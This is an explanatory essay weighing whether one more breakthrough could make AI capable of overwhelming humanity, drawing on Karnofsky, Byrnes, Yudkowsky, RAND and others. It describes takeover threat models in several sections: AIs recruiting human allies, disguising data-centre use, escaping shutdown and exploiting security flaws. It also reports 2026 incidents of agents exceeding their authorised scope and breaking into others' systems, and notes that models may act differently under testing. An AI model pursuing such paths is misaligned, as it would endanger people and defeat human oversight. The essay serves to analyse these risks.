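# Could one more breakthrough make AI capable enough to overwhelm humanity?

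## What does "one breakthrough away" mean?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argue that the field may be one discovery away from systems that could overpower humanity. They think this discovery could come at any time, and that large further gains would quickly follow because many improvements would by then be easy to make. The claim is about what such systems could do, not whether they would want to harm people.

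Versions of this claim reached the general press in the autumn of 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. She expects that if AI repeatedly improves itself, the resulting systems will be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". According to the magazine, other researchers dispute many premises of such forecasts, and even most people who fear these extreme risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

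### The argument in four steps

1. Some level of AI capability would be enough to overwhelm humanity, that is, to take lasting control from humans even if they resist together.
2. Present AI may lack only one important piece.
3. Someone could find that piece at any time.
4. Once someone finds it, further gains would come fast, because many of them are easy.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets the threshold at about human ability across a wide range of fields, while The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) sets it higher, at machines that outperform humans on most tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who speak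 of AI overwhelming humanity usually mean superintelligence, but a very large number of fast AGI copies working together might also be enough.

Any of the four claims can be false while the others hold. Intelligence alone may not be enough to defeat eight billion people who control the factories, the armies and the power supply, in which case no discovery in computer science would be enough. Present AI may lack five things, so that adding one of them would improve it only modestly. The missing piece may exist but take forty years to find. Or a laboratory might find it next spring, but the gains might still arrive at an ordinary pace because each one takes months of experiments on scarce hardware.

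The claim that AI lacks a single piece would also be false, though not reassuringly so, if AI lacked nothing and the continued growth of existing systems were enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, allowed for this possibility in a 2023 TED talk when he guessed that superintelligence would arrive after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models.

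Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that not knowing when a breakthrough in AI will come is different from knowing that it is far off. It may take another ten years or come tomorrow, they write on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* They compare the situation to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear chain reactions and warned the United States in 1939, but could not have known that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They add that superforecasters, who have outstanding records in prediction contests, gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

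Such misses are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure the danger is decades away. But we cannot infer from them how likely the discovery is in a given year, and it could come "at any time" whether that chance is low or high. If the chance of finding the piece is the same number *p* every year, the chance of finding it within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over five years, that is about 5 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, 23 per cent if *p* is 5 per cent, and 83 per cent if *p* is 30 per cent.

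### What "realistic" means

A realistic possibility here means an outcome that is too probable to ignore, but not necessarily one we predict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, uses the phrase this way in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he calls humanity losing control over its future during 2027 "a realistic possibility, although unlikely". How probable an outcome must be before we should take it seriously depends on the stakes. Few people carry an umbrella for a 2 per cent chance of rain, but the same chance of a crash would keep most people off an aircraft.

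Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives 0.9 to the claim that some AI could overwhelm humanity, 0.5 to the claim that exactly one piece is missing, 0.4 to someone finding it within ten years, and 0.3 to fast gains afterwards. Combining the four steps gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.054, or 5.4 per cent. That would be alarming for an outcome of this kind, even though the reader thinks fast gains are unlikely. A second reader who gives fast gains 0.03 but agrees on everything else gets about half of one per cent.

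Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities is only correct if the steps are independent, and they are not. Each step needs its probability given that the earlier ones hold. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the chance of finding the piece is 0.8, and so is the chance of fast gains afterwards. If it is hard, both chances are 0.1. Each claim then has an average probability of 0.45, and multiplying the two averages gives about 0.20, but the actual chance that both hold is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 2, or about 0.33. Dependence can also make the combined probability lower than simple multiplication suggests. An idea that is easy to find might turn up early in a weak form, in several laboratories at once, which would make a sudden leap less likely.

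The product also covers only the case where one more breakthrough is needed. The total probability of disaster includes the chance that existing methods are enough to cause it.

### How developers train a language model

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are built around large language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The training software then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 1 per cent, the penalty is 4.6. At 90 per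 cent, it would be 0.1. An algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens.

Without anyone typing them in, the parameters come to encode rules of grammar and facts of geography because these improve the predictions. Some capacity for reasoning arises in the same way, since a system that can follow a proof can more easily predict its last line.

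A network with only this training continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the patterns in the better attempts more likely. In programming and mathematics, a computer can do the scoring, for example by running code against tests. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in those two fields, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, and both are true of choosing a new research direction.

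All of this takes computing power, or "compute". A common rule of thumb is that the text-prediction stage takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a network of 100 billion parameters that processes 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. More compute allows a larger network, more text and more rounds of reinforcement learning. It also allows a finished model to work longer on each question, and a company to run more copies and test more ideas. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as running one. That ratio is rough, because the compute needed to run a model depends on how much work it does. Still, she reasonably infers that the hardware used to train one AI researcher could afterwards run a great many copies of it, and much of the argument about rapid gains depends on this inference.

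AI improves through better methods as well as more compute, and better methods can achieve the same performance with less compute. Here, a "breakthrough" means a new idea or method that lets AI do something that more compute and ordinary refinement would not soon have made possible.

### Three versions of the claim

People who talk about one more breakthrough often have different events in mind.

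Some expect a new paradigm, a different basic way of building AI, to replace language models. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the classic form of this scenario, which it associates above all with Yudkowsky. In it, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, on so little hardware that the essay calls it a "brain in a box in a basement". The essay's author, Steven Byrnes, makes a case for expecting such a paradigm. If he is right, the test scores of today's language models are a poor guide to how close the danger is, because the dangerous system would not be developed from those models.

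Others expect developers to keep language models and add one missing ability. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* suggests flexible reasoning, the ability to learn in one field and apply the lesson in another. Language models already draw on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and can work with far longer passages at once than a person can. An AI that gained the missing ability would have those advantages immediately, so even a clumsy early version might outdo people. The four steps fit this missing-piece version most closely. Its weakest part is the claim about early versions, because new techniques tend to work badly at first. If developers improve this one in stages, AI would become more capable gradually rather than in one leap.

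The "breakthrough" can also be a threshold that involves no new idea, the point at which AI can do AI research by itself, so that each system helps to build a better successor. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "superhuman AI researcher" for roughly this point. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI to help them. The finding most often cited for this version comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put progress at the company at about twice its earlier pace, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

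Mixing these versions leads to bad inferences. Rapid progress with existing methods supports the idea of a threshold and weakens the case that anything essential is missing. Persistent failure at some kind of work has the opposite effect. Someone alarmed by both the speed of current AI and the thought of a missing piece is worried about two different futures. The probabilities of those futures can be added, but much of the evidence that raises one lowers the other.

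### From Good to the present

The statistician Irving John Good published the underlying idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" and argued, in Scientific American's paraphrase, that a system intelligent enough to rewrite itself would produce a series of successors, each smarter than the last and more capable of further improvement. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The reasoning is that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work also surpasses them at designing machines.

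This core does not settle how much each round of improvement yields. If each round brings half the gain of the one before, the total can never exceed twice the first gain, but if each round brings more than the one before, the total has no such ceiling. Scientific American cites AlphaGo Zero to illustrate how fast self-improvement can be. The company DeepMind built that program in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned from millions of games against itself and within days could beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players. But unlike research, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner at the end of every game.

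Yudkowsky made Good's idea more precise. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* presents his 2008 text on an AI rewriting its own cognitive machinery as the canonical explanation of why progress might come in a jump. The essay also distinguishes discontinuous progress from extremely fast progress, since Good's phrase covers both. Progress is discontinuous if it switches to a new mode of growth, which appears as a step in capability or in its rate of change. Without such a switch, progress can still be extremely fast if it follows a single curve that keeps getting steeper. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide readership in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*.

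Language models then made gradual progress easier to picture. In March 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse cited the view of Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, that AI was more likely to become useful to AI research step by step, which might give people time to intervene. Mother Jones reports that by November 2026 Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. The two views are compatible, because gradual progress can still become dangerous soon.

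### The strongest systems in late 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google completed its Gemini 4 series and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week if a computer can check the answer, according to METR's latest tests, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, although METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. In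 OpenAI's own research, its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided by October, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam sees the gap between these figures and the week-long benchmark tasks as a sign that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

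## Could any AI overwhelm humanity?

The first step of the argument is that some AI could overwhelm humanity, whatever its motives. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts, in which people either turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. An AI able to overwhelm humanity would be dangerous on both paths, since whoever commanded it could use it to do so.

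Two separate arguments support this step. One is that AIs could outnumber us, and the other is that they could outthink us.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity through their numbers. He supposes that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, without explaining why they would, and asks whether they would succeed. He counts it as defeat only if they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us, which excludes subtle manipulation. He also assumes that the AIs are no cleverer than people and have no bodies, but that each can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.

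The argument starts from the fact that the hardware used to train an AI can afterwards run many copies of it. Copies with the skills of scientists, software engineers and traders can earn money to buy more hardware, which can run more copies. Some can also look for ways to run each copy on less computing power. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as big as the human one. He compares this to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to take down our civilisation over the internet. We would worry about them even though they weren't physically here.

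Copies have other advantages over an equal number of people. They do not sleep, and an operator can speed some of them up, within limits, by giving them more hardware. Copies of one model also start with the same knowledge and can exchange messages with very little effort, whereas a human organisation of that size spends years on recruitment, training and meetings.

Karnofsky accepts that switching off servers would hinder the AIs, but he does not think it would save us. The AIs would need servers that people could not or would not shut down. They might recruit human allies, through deception, threats or genuine promises, to rent property and servers for them. Or they might make a company's data centre appear to be doing its normal work while they used it for their own purposes. Once such a base had enough money, allies and weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate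 to attack many small countries today.

The least certain part of this story is the middle, when there are too many AIs to ignore but people could still unplug them. Karnofsky expects the AIs to get through this period because people will install them throughout the economy for profit. He thinks severely rationing AI may be even more dangerous, because a single escaped system would have plenty of idle computing power to copy itself onto.

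### How many copies?

To estimate the size of the first population, suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days. That is 25 times the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that *Foom & Doom 1* gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the machines perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Dividing this rate by the operations one copy needs each second gives the number of copies that can run at once.

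Nobody knows how many operations per second a human-level AI would need. A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵. A footnote in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* implies the same central figure in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing future AI will need partly by comparison with brains. At that rate, the machines could run about 58,000 copies of such an AI.

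The number of copies is much larger if each one needs only as much computing power as a language model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model uses 100 billion. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter used, a third as many as in training, which also involves working out how to adjust the parameters. At 20 tokens a second, one copy needs 4 × 10¹² operations a second, so the same machines could run about 14 million copies.

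Karnofsky's own estimate is the largest of the three when all are converted into years of work. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each.

| Estimate | Operations in training | Operations per second for each copy | Years of work |
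|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that needs as much as a brain | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | about 16,000 |
| Copy that needs as much as a language model | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10¹² | about 4 million |
| Karnofsky | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 300 million |

Karnofsky's total is 20,000 times the brain-based total because he assumes a training run 2,000 times larger and copies that each need a tenth of the computing power. He had in mind a system built around 2036. His 300 million copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the United States armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. By contrast, 58,000 people would fit in a large football stadium. Even if that many copies worked 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would do the work of about 240,000 full-time employees.

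All of these figures assume that the hardware runs copies of a model as efficiently as it trains the model, but in practice it does not. When a model generates text, its chips spend much of their time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. Operators reduce this waste by processing many conversations together, but long documents take up memory and limit how many they can combine. At a tenth of its training efficiency, the hardware would run 1.4 million copies instead of 14 million.

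A more important assumption is that each copy can do a person's work. The language models of 2026 cannot yet do so reliably. OpenAI's agents, for instance, still cannot finish most four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided. If a competent copy needs a much larger model, or must produce far more text to reach a good answer, fewer copies will fit on the same machines. But the calculation also leaves out the developer's other hardware, and including it would raise the number of copies.

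If the brain-based estimate is right, a training run of this size would yield an AI workforce the size of one very large company's, which is too small to overwhelm humanity. Karnofsky's argument would then depend on that workforce growing afterwards. Growth requires chips, buildings and electricity, which people would supply at first.

### Winning by intelligence

The older argument is that an AI far cleverer than us would not need large numbers. Nick Bostrom called such an AI's abilities "cognitive superpowers". In Karnofsky's summary, such a system could break into software across the world, manipulate people, quickly create great wealth and design cheap weapons that would overpower any army. It could also plan well enough to avoid making any attempt that people might detect and stop.

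This list covers what a superintelligence might achieve but not why the opportunities would exist. Steven Byrnes gives a reason in *Foom & Doom 1*, using an idea he credits to Yudkowsky and Christiano. They call unexploited opportunities to gain power or influence "free energy". Examples include profitable trades that nobody has made, computer chips that nobody has hacked, secured or bid up in price, and people whom nobody has yet manipulated or taught to resist manipulation.

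How much free energy there is to exploit depends on the skill of whoever is looking for it. A flaw in a widely used program may go unnoticed for ten years because no one is skilled enough to find it. A mediocre AI may therefore find nothing to exploit in a world where a superintelligent one might find a great deal.

Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up the free energy before a dangerous one arrives, by repairing the software flaws, making the profitable trades and putting the spare chips to work. Byrnes replies that weaker AIs can use up only the opportunities they can find. If mediocre AIs spread around the world for five years before a superintelligence appeared, it would still find everything they had missed, and could use those opportunities to outbid or crush the weaker AIs. He calls this a decisive strategic advantage, the ability of one AI to defeat or take over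 all its competition.

Byrnes thinks adding an intermediate stage does not solve the problem. Whether the path from today's AI to superintelligence has three stages or five, he expects at least one of them to offer enough untapped opportunities that the first AI to reach it could overpower everything before it. If the path had a hundred stages, each might give its leader only a small advantage, which rivals could match before it became decisive. Byrnes thinks such gradual progress is implausible because he expects a new paradigm to go from nearly useless to superintelligent within two years.

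A commenter on the essay disputes this expectation, arguing that weaker versions of the new paradigm would come first and that developers might combine them with language models. The commenter also expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big computing cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Free energy is a good explanation of why a large lead would be dangerous, but it gives us no reason to think that anyone will get one.

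Some opportunities may also be out of reach for any intelligence. Sceptics point out that many problems in science are too large to solve by calculation alone. To describe the electrons in a molecule exactly, a computer needs a number for every possible arrangement. With ten positions along each of three dimensions, describing *N* electrons takes 10³ᴺ numbers. For 27 electrons that is 10⁸¹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A molecule of glucose has 96 electrons. Scientists therefore use approximations and check them by experiment. An AI trying to invent a new weapon would have to do the same, which would take time and laboratories and might attract attention.

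This objection is strong against stories in which an AI designs a decisive weapon in an afternoon, but much weaker against an AI that experiments faster than people do or relies on weapons people already know how to make. Approximations can also be very good. For example, the program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately without solving the exact equations.

Sceptics also doubt that one AI would be good at everything a takeover requires. All complex software has bugs, and even brilliant people have blind spots. Developers would remove the flaws that affected an AI's paid work, but they might never discover that it was bad at running a war. Specialised AIs might also beat a general one in each field, as specialist runners and swimmers beat triathletes. But companies want AI that can plan, persuade, defend computer networks and manage large organisations, so they will train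 for many of the skills a takeover requires. A group of specialised AIs could also divide the work of a takeover between them.

### Electricity and chips

AI needs electricity and chips, which people currently provide. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply, so any AI that wants to survive has a reason not to try. Byrnes considers two ways AI could overcome this dependence. In the slower one, AI gains influence first, the world spends a few decades building more chips and robots, and people become dispensable only at the end. Byrnes himself believes AIs could kill everyone after very little preparation and then rebuild the industry they needed. He finds this much more plausible if the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, as he expects.

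That expectation rests on his guess that a human-level AI would need only about one gaming graphics card. Even if he is right, the surviving AIs would find it hard to keep their hardware running. Chips and power equipment eventually fail, and a chip factory depends on pure chemicals, spare parts and specialised machines from suppliers in many countries. Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could work out how to replace these supplies, but they would also need enough robots for the physical work.

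An AI that wanted control would not have to stop depending on human workers, since it could keep them at work. Human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. Power station workers could in principle strike against an AI government, but a strike would also cut off their own heating, water and hospitals. The strike would also need very wide support, because an AI that could pay or threaten enough operators could keep its most important sites running. So our control of electricity and chips protects us only if enough of us are willing and able to withhold them together.

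### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Michael Vermeer led the study, working with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. The AI had to kill every human being, so the collapse of civilisation did not count.

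The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI launched all the nuclear warheads in the world, of which there are more than 12,000, some people would probably survive. Humans live in too many places, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The team worried more about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

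They found that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, if an AI could organise their production without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need to do to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and be able to carry on without humans afterwards. The team thought that someone could plausibly build an AI that can do all four, perhaps by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the study's conclusion that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out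 humanity on its own, but could still cause considerable devastation with the right instructions, access and authority.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, responded with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI could likewise take control of the world first, then cause extinction by any means and at any speed it chose.

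The Observatory is right that control is easier to achieve than extinction, and step 1 only requires control. But the bombing of Rotterdam is a poor guide to how much easier it is. When Germany bombed the city, its army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, with tanks, aircraft and paratroopers. The Dutch surrendered because Germany could clearly destroy more cities, and German forces then occupied the country. To repeat this, an AI would need something to do the work of the army. A commenter on the Observatory's reply similarly says the Observatory should have offered a concrete strategy the AI could use.

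Robots or human allies might let a hostile AI act in the physical world. In separate work on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from giving hostile AI a body, but adds that existing security practices could reduce the risk if people applied them properly. In another RAND scenario, AI controls drones, robots, and water and power systems. Human allies already exist, and the Observatory suggests that an AI could hire them with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. It would still have to keep enough of them loyal once they realised what they were working for.

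### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between capability and power in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Capability is what a system can do, and power is how much it can change in the world. A brilliant general in a prison cell is very capable but has little power. Similarly, people decide whether an AI may spend money, sign contracts or operate machinery, and they could build a much more capable AI without giving it any more authority.

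Limiting an AI's power is difficult because the AI can use its capability to gain more. For example, an AI that can find security flaws may gain access nobody meant to give it. People also have commercial reasons to hand over power. A company that lets AI run its warehouses may undercut one that requires human approval for every decision. Restrictions on power can work, but somebody has to keep enforcing them, even when an AI could get around them or a company could profit from loosening them.

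A single breakthrough could make AI much more capable in a short time, but it would not immediately create any robots, factories or legal authority. An AI that appeared suddenly would at first have to rely on software, money and persuasion. If AI improved gradually over twenty years, people would probably have put it in charge of far more machinery by the time it became dangerous, so it would need less intelligence to take over than an AI that appeared suddenly. A sudden breakthrough would, however, give people less time to prepare.

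For this reason, step 1 does not describe one fixed level of intelligence. It is easy to believe if billions of coordinated AIs already run most factories and armies, and also plausible if a superintelligence has a long lead over its rivals. It is much harder to believe if the AIs are 58,000 human-level copies in the data centres of a company whose staff can turn off the power.

Some well-known scepticism about AI catastrophe does not really dispute that an AI could overwhelm humanity. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that AI companies are not very close to building systems that could threaten us, and that even a superintelligent AI would be a tool that did what people told it to do. But it also warns that such a tool could be extremely dangerous if people specified its task badly. Its example is Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make paper clips and ends up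 fighting the people who want to stop it. Brookings says the AI would probably win that fight. It therefore disagrees with those who fear AI mostly about timing.

Part of the Brookings case on timing is already out of date. In July 2025, Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. OpenAI's agents have since begun to complete many research tasks of a few hours without help.

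El Louadi (2025) is more dismissive and calls the existential threat from AI a speculative hypothesis that a financial bubble has amplified. The hypothesis is certainly speculative, since nobody can test it by experiment. The bubble is less relevant, because a crash might delay buying chips for years but would not change what an AI could do once someone had bought enough of them.

### Rival AIs and failed attempts

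Many companies and governments will have powerful AI, so an AI that tried to seize power might have to defeat other AIs as well as people. Karnofsky does not find this reassuring. He argues that if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, what matters is the total strength of AIs compared with humans. That is true, but he assumes that the AIs would cooperate, and two AIs that want to control the world for different purposes are enemies. If a thousand obedient AIs confronted every disobedient one of equal ability, making AI more capable would strengthen the defenders too.

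This would protect us less if the defenders had the same weaknesses. Suppose each of ten guards has a 50 per cent chance of missing an attack. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. If the guards are identical copies that all make the same mistake, the chance is still 50 per cent. Most leading AIs are language models trained by similar methods on similar text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. Defenders may also have to protect every hospital and water system, while an attacker can choose just one to target.

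Byrnes argues that a newcomer with a large enough lead would defeat the defenders, however many there were. An AI strong enough to secure every data centre on Earth against all possible attackers would itself have a decisive strategic advantage, so people would have to trust it.

Sceptics hope that failed takeover attempts would warn us in time. An AI that waits until it is stronger risks losing its chance to a newer model with different goals, so it might prefer a 10 per cent chance of success now to no chance next year. Most such attempts would fail, and after each one people would tighten security, spend more on safety research and perhaps ban the type of AI responsible, making later attempts harder.

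Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which previously peaceful people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. Governments may also be slow to react. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, governments have no common framework for analysing such incidents, and experts disagree on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs are best. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently during tests.

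### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope during tests and had broken into other organisations' systems. These incidents make Karnofsky's assumption that AIs could find and use security flaws to operate where they had no permission more credible. They also show that a developer's instructions and technical barriers do not always keep an agent within its task.

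They are much weaker evidence that AI could defeat a society. Breaking into a computer system is only one of the abilities a takeover would require, and an intruder can often succeed briefly because nobody is looking for it yet. A society that knew it was under attack could disconnect networks, shut down data centres and send in the police or the army. It would be far more alarming if an agent kept its own servers, income and human helpers for months while its developer and several governments tried to remove it.

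## Is current AI missing one piece?

Step 2 of the argument is that present AI lacks one important piece and would be vastly more capable with it. An old reason to believe this is that fairly modest changes to an ape's brain seem to have produced a species that could fly to the moon.

### Humans, chimpanzees and thresholds

Yudkowsky and Soares compare human and chimpanzee brains in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It. Both brains have the same main parts. Ours have somewhat different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, but no extra module for engineering. The main difference is that ours are three or four times larger. Human brains grew gradually, yet the gap in achievement between the two species is enormous. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence has at least one threshold where a little more of the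 same thing brings a much larger result.

Their model for this is a nuclear chain reaction. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation per neutron in the current one. A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons has about 1,000 × *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. If *k* is 0.99, about 370 remain after 100 generations and probably none after 1,000. If *k* is 1.01, there are about 2,700 after 100 generations and 21 million after 1,000. Adding a little uranium moves *k* smoothly from just below one to just above it, without changing how each collision works.

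So a smooth graph of AI progress doesn't guarantee smooth consequences. But a threshold of this kind needs something that multiplies, and a larger brain doesn't multiply anything by itself, so to apply the comparison to our ancestors, we have to identify what was multiplying.

Culture is a good candidate. If each person who can make a fishing net teaches 0.9 others on average before dying, the skill will eventually disappear. If each teaches 1.1, it will spread, and some learners will improve the net. A slightly better memory or a slightly richer language could move a species from the first situation to the second. Its tools could then improve for thousands of years without further change to its brain.

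The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that such accumulated culture explains much of our success. He points to European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, because the explorers didn't know what to eat there or how to prepare it. He also cites tests in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from others. If Henrich is right, comparing a chimpanzee with an engineer exaggerates what the larger brain does on its own.

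Neuron counts also make the human brain look less exceptional. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates them by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. By her figures, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. She estimates that a chimpanzee has about a third as many in total and six or seven billion in the cortex. An African elephant has about 257 billion, but fewer than six billion are in its cortex. The human total is roughly what she would expect for a primate brain of that size.

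Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), uses the same picture to argue that humans crossed a threshold that AI cannot cross again. He estimates that our ancestors' brains got about ten times more "training" than other primates' brains, roughly threefold from size, threefold from a longer childhood, and the rest from small design changes. This was enough for language, which let people share thoughts and build on them. Cannell calls that a one-time transition, and language models start after it because they learned from its products.

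Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. They write that because AI had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the beginning, none of these is guaranteed to act as a threshold for it. They suggest instead that AI may have weaknesses our ancestors never had, such as poor long-term memory, and that something may "click" once developers fix them. That is possible, but it is a new hypothesis, and the chimpanzee comparison does little to support it.

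Paul Christiano has objected that evolution was not selecting for skill at science. Natural selection favoured apes that survived and had offspring, and a better grasp of mechanics may have helped little with either. So apes could have been a small change away from a great talent for technology for millions of years without evolving it. AI developers test every new model for useful work and build on whatever improves it, so they are more likely to find such a talent early, in a weak form. But they can only do this for abilities they know how to test.

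AI models have already grown by far more than the tripling in size that separates human brains from chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion and GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate, had about 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase in four years, or more than six triplings. The models improved greatly, but no single tripling seemed comparable to the step from chimpanzee to human. The next one still might be, since nobody knows where a threshold lies. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI may only need to grow another three or four times, or may need a new design and a decade of science.

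### Byrnes's case for a new paradigm

Steven Byrnes also starts from the brain, but his argument is about how it learns. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it starts as a more or less uniform learning system with random settings, then learns to see, speak and invent theories. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting explanations of how the cortex works. Byrnes argues that if one were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a simulation that did everything a cortex does. Nobody has done this, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

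Byrnes also claims that this algorithm is fairly simple. The brain's design has to fit in our genome, which he calls rather small, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet with that one design, humans have invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models do not have it. He thinks developers make up for this with huge amounts of computing power and engineering work.

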